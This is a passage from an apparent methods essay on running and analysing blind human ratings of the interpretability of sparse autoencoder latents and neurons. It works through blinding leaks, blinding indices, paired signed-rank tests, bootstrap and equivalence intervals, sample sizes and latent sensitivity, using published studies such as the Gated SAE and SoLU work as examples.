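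In models of up to 40 layers, raters accepted about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model the gap was much smaller, at 42% against 33%. The model with only the extra normalisation scored about halfway between the SoLU and ordinary models of its size, so some of the improvement may come from the normalisation rather than from SoLU.

Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about this measure because it covers only strong activations. Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range because of the same concern. Elhage and colleagues doubted the measure most for models designed to make strong activations clean. Blinding kept the raters from favouring SoLU, but it could not make up for the weaker activations that the display left out.

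The same team also did an informal check without blinding. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a single neuron by whether they fitted its apparent meaning. Some examples were taken before the extra normalisation and some after it. Among examples where the neuron was weakly active, those taken after normalisation failed to fit much more often. The team warned that the result might be biased, though they thought the effect was too striking to be just bias. Shuffling the examples and hiding which stage each came from would have removed most of the doubt with little extra work.

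### How a display gives away the source

Removing the method's name may not blind raters, because the evidence can look different for each source. Activation density is an obvious clue. A latent that is active on one token in a thousand will usually have one or two highlighted words in a passage, while a neuron may have dozens. Organisers can hide this clue by omitting the overall frequency and highlighting only the token for which they chose the excerpt. But raters then can't see whether the latent was also active on neighbouring words, which they sometimes need to know to work out what it represents.

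Negative values can also reveal that a unit is a neuron, and may have done so for some neurons in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Showing only positive activations hides this difference, but it also hides half the behaviour of a unit that takes large values in both directions. Neurons inside the MLP cause less trouble because the activation functions commonly used there produce only slightly negative outputs or none.

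The shading in the SoLU displays may have given raters a subtler clue to which model the snippets came from. SoLU suppresses small values, so its snippets could have contained fewer faintly shaded tokens than those from an ordinary model. A rater who knew how SoLU worked might have noticed this, though the published results do not show whether anyone did.

No template can hide clues that are in the text the raters are judging. A rater who sees Korean text in one row and an HTTP request in the next will suspect that the item is a neuron. This does little harm if the item deserves a No anyway, but on a borderline item the rater may give up looking for the pattern that would connect the rows.

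The transcoder study contains a measurable leak of this kind. The researchers labelled 16 of the SAE's interpretable latents and 6 of the transcoder's "context-free", meaning that they seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. A rater who had come to associate such latents with SAEs would have guessed the source correctly for 16 of these 22.

Without the context-free latents, raters found 35 interpretable transcoder latents and 22 interpretable SAE latents, a much larger gap than 41 to 38. Transcoder latents may depend more on context, which would make them more interesting. However, the researchers do not say whether they assigned the "context-free" label before or after they looked up the sources. A box for the label on the rating form would have made it clear that they assigned it before.

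In case studies elsewhere in the same paper, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what a latent responds to by tracing the latents that feed into it, without reading the text that activates it. The hidden text could leak in a different way here, because latents in the model's first layer mostly respond to single tokens, so a list of the active ones reveals much of the text. In six of the case studies, they therefore did not let themselves use that information.

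### Asking raters to guess

To check whether raters could tell where items came from, organisers can show each rater a sample of the items again and ask them to guess the source of each one. They do this after the last rating and before anyone opens the key. Asking during the main session would start raters thinking about the source.

Medical researchers summarise such guesses with Bang's blinding index, which Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) explain in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*. For the items from one source, it is

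$$\text{BI} = \frac{\text{correct guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{all answers, including "don't know"}}$$

The index is 1 if every guess is correct, 0 if correct and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if every guess is wrong. Suppose raters guess the source of 50 transcoder latents, and are correct on 32, wrong on 13 and answer "don't know" on 5. The index is (32 − 13) / 50 = 0.38. If the answers are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.62. A rough convention is to treat blinding as adequate when the index is within 0.2 or 0.3 of zero, so 0.38 would suggest that blinding may be inadequate. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues advise against relying too much on those cutoffs.

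A single index can mislead because raters may prefer one answer. The organisers should calculate the index for each source and add the two. The table shows possible results for 50 SAE latents if the transcoder index is 0.38.

| Guesses for the SAE latents (correct, wrong, don't know) | SAE index | Sum of both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32, 13, 5 | 0.38 | 0.76 | Raters can often tell the sources apart |
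| 13, 32, 5 | −0.38 | 0 | Raters tend to answer "transcoder" for everything |

An acupuncture trial shows an extreme form of the second pattern. All 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, for an index of 1, and 19 of the 21 who received the sham treatment also thought it was real, for an index of −0.81. Taken alone, the index of 1 would suggest that blinding had failed completely, but the two indices sum to only 0.19. Two strongly negative indices would instead mean that people could tell the sources apart but had their names the wrong way round.

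A rater who used only one clue, guessing "SAE" for the 22 context-free latents and "transcoder" for the other 78, would be right 60 times out of 100. The index would be 0.76 for the transcoder and −0.36 for the SAE, which sum to 0.40.

One of the trials that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed fairly closely resembles a latent study, because experts judged material from two sources. Cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations made by either an AI system or a sonographer, a specialist in ultrasound imaging, then guessed which had made each one. Over about 3,500 answers, the indices were 0.07 for the AI and 0.09 for the sonographers, so the cardiologists could hardly tell them apart.

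"Don't know" answers can make the blinding index misleading. If raters correctly identify 15 of 100 latents and answer "don't know" for the rest, the index is only 0.15, which suggests good blinding even though every guess was right. The share of "don't know" answers also depends heavily on how the question is worded. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* compares two trials in which that share was 60% and 99%, although its authors thought the blinding was equally good in both. They recommend leaving the option out. A rating study can do the same and ask raters how confident they are in each guess, which would still separate hunches from recognition.

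### What a correct guess means

A high index does not show why raters guessed correctly. Webster and colleagues report that the 2001 CONSORT guideline recommended testing whether blinding had worked, but later versions dropped the recommendation because the results can mislead people about why blinding failed. In a drug trial, for example, patients may guess they are on the real drug because they are getting better.

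The same can happen with latents. Suppose raters judge 50 latents and 50 neurons, and answer Yes for 40 of the latents and 10 of the neurons. When asked for the source, they guess "latent" for every item they answered Yes and "neuron" for every item they answered No. They are right about 40 items of each type and wrong about 10, so both indices are 0.6, even if the display contained no clues to the source.

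Calculating the index separately for each verdict helps a little. Among the Yes items in this example, the index is 1 for latents and −1 for neurons, which sum to 0, so the guesses contain no information beyond the verdicts. But raters who recognised neurons by their format and marked them down for it could give exactly the same answers, so the guesses alone cannot show whether raters reached the verdict or suspected the source first.

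Before the main session, the organisers could run a cleaner test by replacing every letter in some displays with an "x", leaving the highlighting, numbers and layout unchanged, and asking a few people who will not be raters to guess the source. If they do better than chance, the format gives clues to the source, and the organisers still have time to fix it. A simple statistical classifier given only the displayed numbers can serve the same purpose. Neither test would catch the context-free latents, which raters recognise from the words.

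Elhage and colleagues and Dunefsky and colleagues both withheld the source from raters in their blind comparisons. Neither group mentions testing whether the raters could guess it, so we don't know if they could.

### Assigning the raters

With a fixed budget, the organisers must choose between more latents and more opinions of each. Three raters who can manage 100 items each could cover 300 latents once, or 100 latents three times. If N is the total number of ratings, k the number of raters per latent, p the share of latents accepted and ρ the correlation between two raters' verdicts on the same latent, the standard error of p is about

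$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big)}$$

With p at 70% and ρ at 0.5, rating 300 latents once each gives a 95% margin of about 5 percentage points, and rating 100 latents three times each gives about 7. The formula ignores differences in strictness between raters. Using one rater per latent is more precise but gives no measure of agreement. A good compromise is for all three raters to rate the same 30 latents and divide another 210 between them. This also takes 300 ratings, but it covers 240 latents and measures how often the raters disagree.

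Whatever the split, each rater should see every condition, because differences between raters can otherwise distort the comparison. In the SoLU study, two of the three annotators accepted about 40% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons, while the third accepted about 20% and 60%. If only the third had judged the ordinary neurons and only the other two had judged the SoLU neurons, the gap would have been about 40 percentage points, twice the gap the other two found.

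After unblinding, the researchers discussed the difference and thought that the third annotator had applied a stricter standard and was less willing to ignore weak activations. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it after seeing the results. A few practice items might have exposed the disagreement earlier. Practice items should come from a separate pool, include clear and borderline cases from every condition, and stay out of the final count. The raters can compare their verdicts and agree on how to treat weak activations, as long as nobody reveals which items were neurons.

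Giving each rater a new random order keeps tiredness and growing experience from affecting one method's ratings more than another's. For 100 items a plain shuffle is enough, since the first half of the session will nearly always contain between 20 and 30 items from each method. In short sessions the balance can be much worse, but organisers can fix this by shuffling within blocks. They shouldn't tell raters how many items from each method a block contains, or the method behind the last few items in each block will be easy to guess.

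Judging 660 neurons once, at one to two minutes each, takes 11 to 22 hours, and a rater's standards may drift over that time. Showing about ten items both early and late makes it possible to check for drift. The rater may remember some of them, so the repeats are best at detecting large changes.

All the SoLU raters were authors. According to the paper's contributions statement, three people analysed the neurons quantitatively, and two of them also explored SoLU neurons informally. People with that experience are more likely to recognise their own method from its style. If the raters include both authors and outsiders, the organisers can check for this by comparing the gap between methods in the two groups' ratings.

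Blinding may also lower scores overall. *Assessing the Quality of Reports of Randomized Clinical Trials* (1996) found that people who judged trial reports blind gave significantly lower and more consistent scores than people who judged them openly. If the same holds for latents, a percentage from authors who knew they were rating their own SAE is probably too high to compare directly with one from a blind study.

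### Rating explanations, prompts and pictures

Several recent studies use these methods to rate something other than latents. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that explains what activates a latent, what the latent makes the model more likely to write and how the two are connected. A language model scored the explanations, and two researchers with SAE experience rated 40 of them without seeing the automated scores or each other's answers.

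There was no rival method to favour, so the blinding served to keep the opinions independent. The researchers made the same pass-or-fail decision about whether the proposed connection was plausible for 37 of the 40 latents, and each agreed with the automated score at least as often. They agreed on only 28 of the 40 when judging whether a latent's input and output had the same meaning, related meanings or no clear connection. The results support the automated scoring, but they cannot show what share of latents people understand, because Liu and colleagues deliberately chose latents with low, middling and high scores, and the raters judged whether an explanation was good.

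Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, compared ways of generating a short prompt that activates a latent as strongly as possible. Three people, one of them an author, rated prompts for 60 latents. For each latent they saw an explanation written by the authors, the dataset examples that activated it most strongly, and one prompt from each of three methods, in random order. The methods were ADAPT, which was new; GCG, an older method that improves a prompt by swapping tokens; and a version of GCG that penalises unnatural text. Raters scored from 1 to 5 how clearly each prompt showed the latent's pattern, and ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than the others.

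Random order stops raters from identifying a method by its position, but the paper does not say that the raters were otherwise blind. GCG usually produces gibberish that mixes languages, scripts and fragments of words. ADAPT begins with text that the model itself considers likely, so its prompts may look different, and an author would be well placed to notice. Each screen also contained exactly one prompt per method, so recognising one made the others easier to identify. Blinding also could not address the choice of latents. Fifty of the 60 came from a sample weighted towards latents on which GCG had struggled, which probably made GCG look worse than it would on typical latents.

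*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* used blind ratings from four human and two AI raters to compare three methods of visualizing latents. The 100 latents came from a transcoder trained on a vision model, and each method generated four images per latent. MACO adjusts an image's pixels directly, DiffExplainer adjusts the prompt given to an image generator, and EnergyDPS, the paper's new method, uses the latent's activation to steer an image generator. Raters saw each set of four images in a grid, without the method's name or the latent's number. They described the concept the images shared and scored its clarity from 1 to 4. The paper reports each rater's average score.

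| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Human 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters preferred EnergyDPS, which is good evidence that its pictures are clearer. They disagreed about the other two methods, so a study with only one rater could have ranked those either way. The scores do not measure how many latents are interpretable, because the same latent could be rated 1 using one method's pictures and 4 using another's.

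The third person's average of 1.02 for MACO means that at least 98 of its 100 grids got the lowest possible score. MACO's images often contain a fine, noisy texture, so this rater may have learned to recognise the method and given it low scores on sight. The rater may also have followed the instructions exactly, since the rubric assigned a 1 to images too unclear to be informative. A better template could not have hidden the texture, because it was part of the images being tested.

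## Analysing the ratings

Once the organisers open the key, they can match every label to its source. They then have to estimate the gap between the methods and the uncertainty in that estimate. The Gated SAE study is the best worked example because Rajamanoharan and colleagues published most of the steps. They compared their new design with the standard one, which they call the baseline.

### Pairing the ratings

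Five raters judged latents from Pythia-2.8B at three sites in each of five layers. At each of the 15 locations, every rater judged one latent from a Gated SAE and one from a baseline SAE, for a total of 150 latents. Seven raters did the same for Gemma-7B at three sites in each of four layers, except that one of them judged two latents from each SAE, so the Gemma total was 192 latents. The ratings form 171 pairs across the two models, each with one Gated SAE latent and one baseline latent judged by the same rater at the same site and layer of the same model.

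The analysis uses the difference within each pair. A strict rater marks both latents down, so the strictness cancels when one label is subtracted from the other. If G is the Gated rating, B the baseline rating and ρ the correlation between them, the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(G - B) = \sigma_G^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_G\sigma_B$$

If the two sets of ratings have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.3, pairing cuts the variance of their mean difference by 30%. The reduction is probably smaller than in a medical trial that gives each patient both treatments, because paired latents come from the same place but are still different latents.

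Pairing controls only for variables that the two ratings share. The list of matched variables does not include sparsity, and the baseline SAEs in the paper's comparisons had 50% more latents to match the extra compute a Gated SAE needs in training. The study therefore compares designs at roughly equal training compute, not equal width.

Raters knew the site of Gemma-7B's attention latents, but both latents in a pair came from the same site, so knowing the site could not reveal the method.

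### Turning labels into numbers

Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted No as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2. On this scale the Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average. That gap is equivalent to 13 in every 100 latents moving up one label, or six or seven moving from No to Yes.

Coding Maybe as exactly halfway between No and Yes is an assumption. Two hypothetical methods show how much it can affect the results.

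| | Yes | Maybe | No | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 1.2 |
| Method B | 40 | 50 | 10 | 1.3 |

Method B has the higher average, but raters clearly accept far more of method A's latents. If Maybe were worth less than 0.8, method A would have the higher average too. When one method has both more Yes answers and fewer No answers, as the transcoder did in the comparison by Dunefsky and colleagues, it has the higher average under any coding that keeps the labels in order. Publishing all three counts lets readers check whether the winner depends on the coding.

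### The signed-rank test

To test whether the Gated latents were more interpretable, the researchers used a one-sided Wilcoxon–Pratt signed-rank test. It ranks the pairs by the size of the difference between their ratings, then compares the ranks of the pairs that favour one method with those that favour the other. Because there are only three labels, many pairs have no difference and many others have differences of the same size. Ten invented pairs show how the test handles both cases.

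| Gated minus baseline | Number of pairs | Positions in the ranking | Rank given to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 to 4 | None |
| +1 or −1 | 3 positive, 1 negative | 5 to 8 | 6.5 |
| +2 or −2 | 1 positive, 1 negative | 9 and 10 | 9.5 |

Tied pairs share the average of the positions they occupy. The zeros take up the lowest positions but contribute nothing to the sum. The positive ranks add up to 3 × 6.5 + 9.5 = 29, out of a possible 45. If the methods were equally interpretable, each non-zero difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. Of the 64 possible combinations of signs, 21 give a sum of 29 or more, so the p-value is 21/64, or 0.33.

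In 1959, the statistician John Pratt proposed keeping the zeros in the ranking. Wilcoxon's usual procedure discards them, so lowering every difference slightly can perversely make the evidence for a positive difference look stronger. Some software still discards zeros by default, including the signed-rank function in the Python library SciPy. For the ten pairs above, discarding the zeros changes the p-value from 0.33 to 0.39. A paper should therefore name the variant it used.

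The zeros also affect how much a large difference counts. In the example, a jump from No to Yes has a rank only about 1.5 times that of a one-label step, although it is twice as large in the 0–1–2 coding. With more zeros, the ratio moves closer to 1, and the test does little more than count the pairs in which each method was rated higher.

For the real data, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report p = 0.060 over all 171 pairs, 0.15 for Pythia-2.8B alone and 0.13 for Gemma-7B alone. If Gated latents were no more interpretable than baseline ones, a result over all 171 pairs at least this favourable to Gated latents would occur about 6% of the time.

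Even that may slightly overstate the evidence. The final version of the paper explains that the researchers tested for a Gated advantage because their estimate was positive. If they chose the direction after seeing the data, they could have found an advantage in either direction, and the fair p-value is about 0.12. They may well have planned to test this direction from the start, since the Gated SAE was the new method, but only a dated analysis plan would have shown that.

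### The bootstrap interval

A p-value doesn't show how large the gap might be. For that, the researchers computed a bootstrap confidence interval, which works as follows:

1. Draw 171 differences at random from the 171 observed ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the mean of this new set.
3. Repeat thousands of times, and sort the means.
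4. For a 90% interval, take the values that cut off the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

They used the BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) version, which shifts the two cut-off points to allow for bias and skew. It does not assume that the differences follow a bell curve, which they cannot do because they are limited to five whole numbers.

The 90% interval for the mean difference runs from 0 to 0.26. The same range appears as a 95% interval in a chart caption in the final version, but as a 90% interval in the main text and the preprint. The p-value fits 90% better, because a 95% interval starting at zero would normally go with a one-sided p-value near 0.025. Calculated from the published figures, the 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.28.

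### Why "no significant difference" is not a tie

The final version concludes that the two kinds of latent are "similarly interpretable". The p-value of 0.06 does not show this, even though it is above the usual threshold of 0.05. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* describes a non-significant result as "merely an absence of evidence for a difference". With four pairs, for example, the smallest p-value that the one-sided signed-rank test can give is 1/16, or about 0.06, so the result could never be significant, however far apart the methods were.

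Researchers can show that any difference between two methods is too small to matter, though no test can show that the methods are exactly equal. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a procedure called two one-sided tests. Researchers first choose a margin, which is the smallest difference they would care about. They then use one test to try to rule out that the new method is better by at least that much, and another to try to rule out that it is worse by at least that much. If they can rule out both at the 5% level, the methods are equivalent within the margin. In practice, researchers usually check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

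The Gated study set no such margin. Its interval of 0 to 0.26 would establish equivalence with a margin of 0.3 either way but not with a margin of 0.2, because the Gated latents might be better by as much as 0.26. Anyone who chose the margin after seeing the interval could therefore reach either conclusion. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a reanalysis of experiments on jurors, limited this freedom by declaring a margin, a standardised difference of 0.20. Two of its studies gave non-significant results. One met the margin, and the other just missed it, with a p-value of 0.051 on the equivalence test. The paper calls the second result inconclusive, although it would have passed with a margin of 0.25.

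Researchers have to base the margin on something other than the study's data. For pain on a 100 mm scale, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives 9 mm, the point at which patients with back pain begin to say they feel "slightly better". An SAE study could base the margin on how much lower a rating researchers would accept in exchange for another benefit. For example, Gated SAEs need about half as many active latents to reconstruct the model's activity equally well. If researchers would accept ten more latents in every hundred going from Yes to No in exchange for that, the margin is 0.2.

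The useful claim is that Gated SAEs are not much less interpretable, which statisticians call non-inferiority. Only the lower side of the margin matters here, since being more interpretable would not count against them. The evidence for non-inferiority is good, because the lower end of the interval is about zero and the study would have passed with any reasonable margin. The preprint's description of Gated latents as "at least comparable" fits the data better than "similarly interpretable".

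Careless ratings make it easier to establish equivalence or non-inferiority, so a study that claims either needs a control comparison in which the same raters do find a difference. The Gated study did not include one.

### How many pairs a study needs

The published interval is enough to plan a larger study. The following figures are calculated from it and do not appear in the paper. Half the width of the interval is 0.13, which is 1.645 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.079. Multiplying by the square root of 171 gives a standard deviation of about 1.03 for the difference within a pair, which is large for a scale from 0 to 2.

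For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, the number of pairs is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\, s}{d}\right)^2$$

where s is the standard deviation. With s at 1.03 and d at 0.13, n is about 390. For an equivalence test, d becomes the margin and 1.282 replaces 0.842, because both one-sided tests have to succeed.

| Aim, with an 80% chance of success | Pairs needed (approximate) |
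|---|---|
| Detect a true difference of 0.30 | 75 |
| Detect a true difference of 0.20 | 165 |
| Detect a true difference of 0.13 | 390 |
| Detect a true difference of 0.07 | 1,350 |
| Show equivalence within 0.20, if the true difference is zero | 230 |
| Show equivalence within 0.10, if the true difference is zero | 910 |

With 171 pairs, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. If the true difference was 0.13, it had only about a 50% chance of a significant result, so p = 0.06 is unsurprising whether or not the Gated latents are slightly better. Rating 390 pairs would take 13 to 26 hours, at one or two minutes for each of the 780 ratings.

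Choosing a sample size to detect the observed difference of 0.13 is risky because that estimate is uncertain. If the true difference were 0.07, a study of 390 pairs would probably miss it. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would change someone's choice of SAE. If that is 0.2, detecting a true difference of 0.07 does not justify rating another thousand pairs.

### One site out of three

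An appendix to the final version breaks the result down by site.

| Site | Mean difference | Confidence interval | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Attention output | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Residual stream | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

Each site supplies 57 of the 171 pairs, so the overall figure of 0.13 is the average of the three site figures. Nearly all of it comes from the MLP outputs.

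Testing three sites gives three chances of a lucky result. If there were no real difference at any site, the chance that at least one of three independent tests would give a p-value of 0.003 or less would be about 0.9%, or 1.8% if the advantage could have gone to either method. The MLP result therefore remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of sites.

A significant result at one site and non-significant results at two others do not show that the sites differ, since the intervals for MLP and attention outputs overlap. That requires comparing the sites directly, which the researchers did with a Friedman test. This test ranks several conditions within matched groups, such as the three sites as judged by one rater in one layer, and checks whether some conditions tend to rank higher. For the gap between Gated and baseline latents, the test gave p = 0.047, which is only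 just significant. The researchers also ran Friedman tests on layers and raters.

| Compared across | p for the labels | p for the gap between methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sites, both models | 0.92 | 0.047 |
| Layers, Pythia-2.8B | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Layers, Gemma-7B | 0.003 | 0.64 |
| Raters, Pythia-2.8B | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Raters, Gemma-7B | 0.03 | 0.76 |

When there is no real effect, about one p-value in twenty falls below 0.05 by chance, so the site result is weaker evidence as one of ten tests than it would be as the only test. The 0.40 gap is also likely to be too high because it is the largest of several estimates. It is best used to plan a new study of MLP outputs alone. About 40 pairs would be enough if the gap really is 0.40, but a careful team would plan for a gap of 0.20 and collect 165 pairs.

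The table also shows what pairing achieved. In Gemma-7B, latents were clearly more interpretable in some layers than in others, and there are weak signs that some raters were stricter than others. A test across both models also found differences between raters (p = 0.01), but raters saw different mixes of the two models, which could explain part of that. Neither kind of variation seems to have changed the gap between methods in Gemma-7B. In Pythia-2.8B, there is little sign that the labels varied by layer or rater, but there are borderline signs that the gap between methods did. Rajamanoharan and colleagues take the differences between raters as a reminder that the judgement is still partly subjective.

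### Error margins for two other studies

Dunefsky and colleagues accepted 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents, a gap of 6 percentage points. Their paper gives no margin of error, but the counts are enough to calculate one:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{50} + \frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{50}} \approx 0.16$$

The 95% interval runs from roughly −10 to +22 points, so the transcoder could be noticeably worse than the SAE or much better. If raters accepted 80% of latents from each method, showing that the two were within 10 points of each other would take about 275 latents per method.

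The JumpReLU study collected 135 ratings for each of its three designs. The same kind of calculation gives a margin of error of up to 8 percentage points either way for the share of latents in any one category, and up to 12 points for the gap between two designs if the ratings are independent. "Similarly interpretable" in that study therefore means that the true gap between any two designs is probably no larger than the observed gap plus about 12 points.

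### Ratings that are not independent

All of these margins are calculated as if the ratings were independent, but they may not be. In Anthropic's 2023 study, the annotator scored 412 activation intervals from only 162 latents and neurons. Intervals from the same latent share one interpretation and one set of logit effects, so their scores tend to be correlated.

If each unit has m intervals and ρ is the correlation between scores from the same unit, N scores carry about as much information as

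$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 412 scores and an average of 2.54 per unit, the effective number is about 233 if the correlation is 0.5 and 184 if it is 0.8. At a correlation of 1 it falls to 162, the number of units. The paper does not report the correlation, but the shared parts of the rubric suggest that it is high. None of this threatens the main finding, because medians of 12 and 0 are too far apart. It would matter a great deal in a comparison of two good SAEs whose medians were 12 and 11.

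The simplest remedy is to average the scores for each latent and analyse one number per latent. If the separate scores are needed, a bootstrap can resample whole latents instead of single scores, keeping all of each latent's intervals together.

Ratings from the same person are also related. Pairing cancels a rater's general strictness but not a tendency to prefer one method's style of latent. In the SoLU study, for example, one annotator found about twice the gap that the other two did. Suppose the raters in the Gated study are 12 different people, and the gap each would find over a very large number of latents varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.2. The 90% margin would then be about 0.16 instead of 0.13. Adding pairs from the same 12 people would never bring it below about 0.09, because the result would still depend on which people took part, and only adding raters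 can reduce that uncertainty.

With a single annotator, as at Anthropic, the interval around a result covers the choice of latents but not the choice of judge.

### When to use an ordinal mixed model

An ordinal mixed model handles the coding of labels and the dependence between ratings together. It treats each label as a coarse reading of a continuous quantity, here how interpretable a latent seems, with thresholds that separate No from Maybe and Maybe from Yes. In one common version, the probability of the kth label is

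$$P(Y = k) = \Phi(\tau_k - \eta) - \Phi(\tau_{k-1} - \eta)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the τs are the thresholds, and η is the sum of the effects of the method, the rater and the latent. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so nobody has to decide that Maybe is worth exactly 1.

This matters most when nearly every latent is good. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and −0.25, and a new method raises η by 0.3. At a site where η starts at 0, the share of Yes answers rises from 60% to 71%, and the average score rises by 0.17. At a site where η starts at 1.5, the share of Yes answers rises only from 96% to 98%, and the average score by 0.02. Judging by the averages, the new method seems to help at the first site and hardly at all at the second. Under the model, both changes reflect the same improvement, but estimating it at the second site would take a lot of data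 because so few answers there are Maybe or No.

In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) measured the benefit of using ordinal models. They fitted ordinal models to ratings of machine-written text, mostly on six-point scales, and used the results to simulate experiments with known differences between two systems. They compared an ordinal mixed model with a linear one, which treats the labels as evenly spaced numbers. The ordinal model detected real differences more often in every setting, and with 50 items it did about as well as the linear model with 100. Its advantage was greatest when differences were small and ratings were noisy, as is usual in comparisons of SAE designs.

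Some of that advantage arises because the artificial ratings followed the ordinal model's own assumptions. The simulations also left out three-point scales and the signed-rank test, so they do not show that the Gated study could have halved its sample.

The model's terms for individual raters and items are called random effects. Howcroft and Rieser recommend one for each rater's general strictness and another for each rater's preference between systems, with similar terms for items. A latent study can't use all of the item terms. Two text generators can answer the same prompt, but each latent belongs to only one SAE, so the model can include an effect for each latent but not one for how a latent's ratings differ between methods. Even the effect for each latent requires several ratings of at least some latents, because a single low rating could come from a hard latent or from a rater being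 unusually harsh at that moment.

For a balanced study like the Gated one, with one rating per latent and every rater judging both methods equally often, the paired difference is easier to explain and probably adequate. The mixed model is better when raters judge different numbers of items from each method, several raters score the same latents, each latent has several scored intervals, or most answers fall at one end of the scale. It also needs enough raters, because three give almost no information about how much raters vary in general. A study that small should report each rater's results separately.

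## What blind ratings miss

The explanation "letters that name musical notes and keys" earned full marks on the 14-point rubric for item 218. If the latent never responds to the notes A and E, because other latents respond to them instead, the explanation is wrong about two of the seven notes. Every marked letter would still fit it, so several raters could write it independently and feel sure of it. The only hint of the error in the display is the unmarked E in the fourth row.

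Blinding doesn't reduce this kind of mistake, because raters should misread a misleading display equally often whichever method it came from. As with borderline latents, the comparison is fair only if both methods produce the same number of misleading displays, and even then both percentages are too high.

### Latents that stay silent

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for latents with this problem. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples, and they measured it in three steps:

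1. Collect 15 activating examples from 2 million tokens of text, each with ten tokens on either side of the active one.
2. Show them to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask for ten new texts with the same traits. The model gets no explanation of the latent, since a vague one could lead it to write the wrong kind of text.
3. Count how many of the new texts activate the latent.

Of 10,000 latents sampled from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million, 2,061 were suitable for testing. Most of these did well, but among the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

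A latent could also fail because GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations, so the researchers ran a blinded check on latents with high interpretability scores. Annotators saw several activating examples and one more text, and rated how closely that text resembled the examples. They did not know whether it was a real activating example, a text written for a different latent, or a new text that had failed to activate this one. They rated 79% of the 62 failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 real ones, and rated only one failed text "unrelated". At that rate, if we discard the failed texts that were not rated "indistinguishable", a latent that activated on 2 of 10 texts would still have activated on only 2 of about 8.

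The 82 latents are 6% of those with high scores, so poor sensitivity is a real but uncommon problem in this sample. The true rate is uncertain because the filters removed 79% of the latents. Some activated too rarely, and others often stopped activating when the researchers shortened the examples that had activated them. The test can also understate a latent's sensitivity. Of the eight latents with high scores and a sensitivity of zero, three may have failed because the new texts began with the crucial words, with no context before them.

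### Why the display cannot show this

As Oikarinen and colleagues objected, activating examples show only how often the explanation fits when the latent is active. Sensitivity is the reverse, how often the latent is active when the explanation fits. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{fits}) = \frac{P(\text{fits} \mid \text{active})\; P(\text{active})}{P(\text{fits})}$$

Suppose the latent in item 218 is active on one token in 100,000 and its explanation fits every time. If letters naming notes also make up one token in 100,000, the latent is active on all of them. If they make up one in 20,000, it misses 80%. The rater could see the same display in both cases, and more activating examples would not help, because they don't show how common such letters are in the whole corpus.

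One known cause of a latent failing to fire on text that fits its description is absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a latent for words starting with S that doesn't fire on "short" and "small" because those words have their own latents. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) explains that in TopK SAEs, a latent can also drop out because other latents scored slightly higher, even though the evidence for it is still in the text.

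Sensitivity can also differ between the SAEs being compared. Tian and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Blind raters could therefore find a wide SAE and a narrow one equally interpretable even if the wide one's latents fail to activate on about twice as many relevant texts.

### Intruder detection

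Nobody can mark a rater's "Yes" as wrong. Some researchers therefore prefer tasks with a known answer, such as intruder detection. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, ran it as follows:

1. Pick one of the latent's ten activation deciles at random and draw four activating examples from it.
2. Add an intruder, a text that activates other latents but not this one.
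3. Cut all five texts to 32 tokens and highlight the active tokens. In the intruder, highlight random tokens, about as many as in the other texts.
4. Ask which of the five is the intruder.
5. Repeat with new examples. The latent's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 20%.

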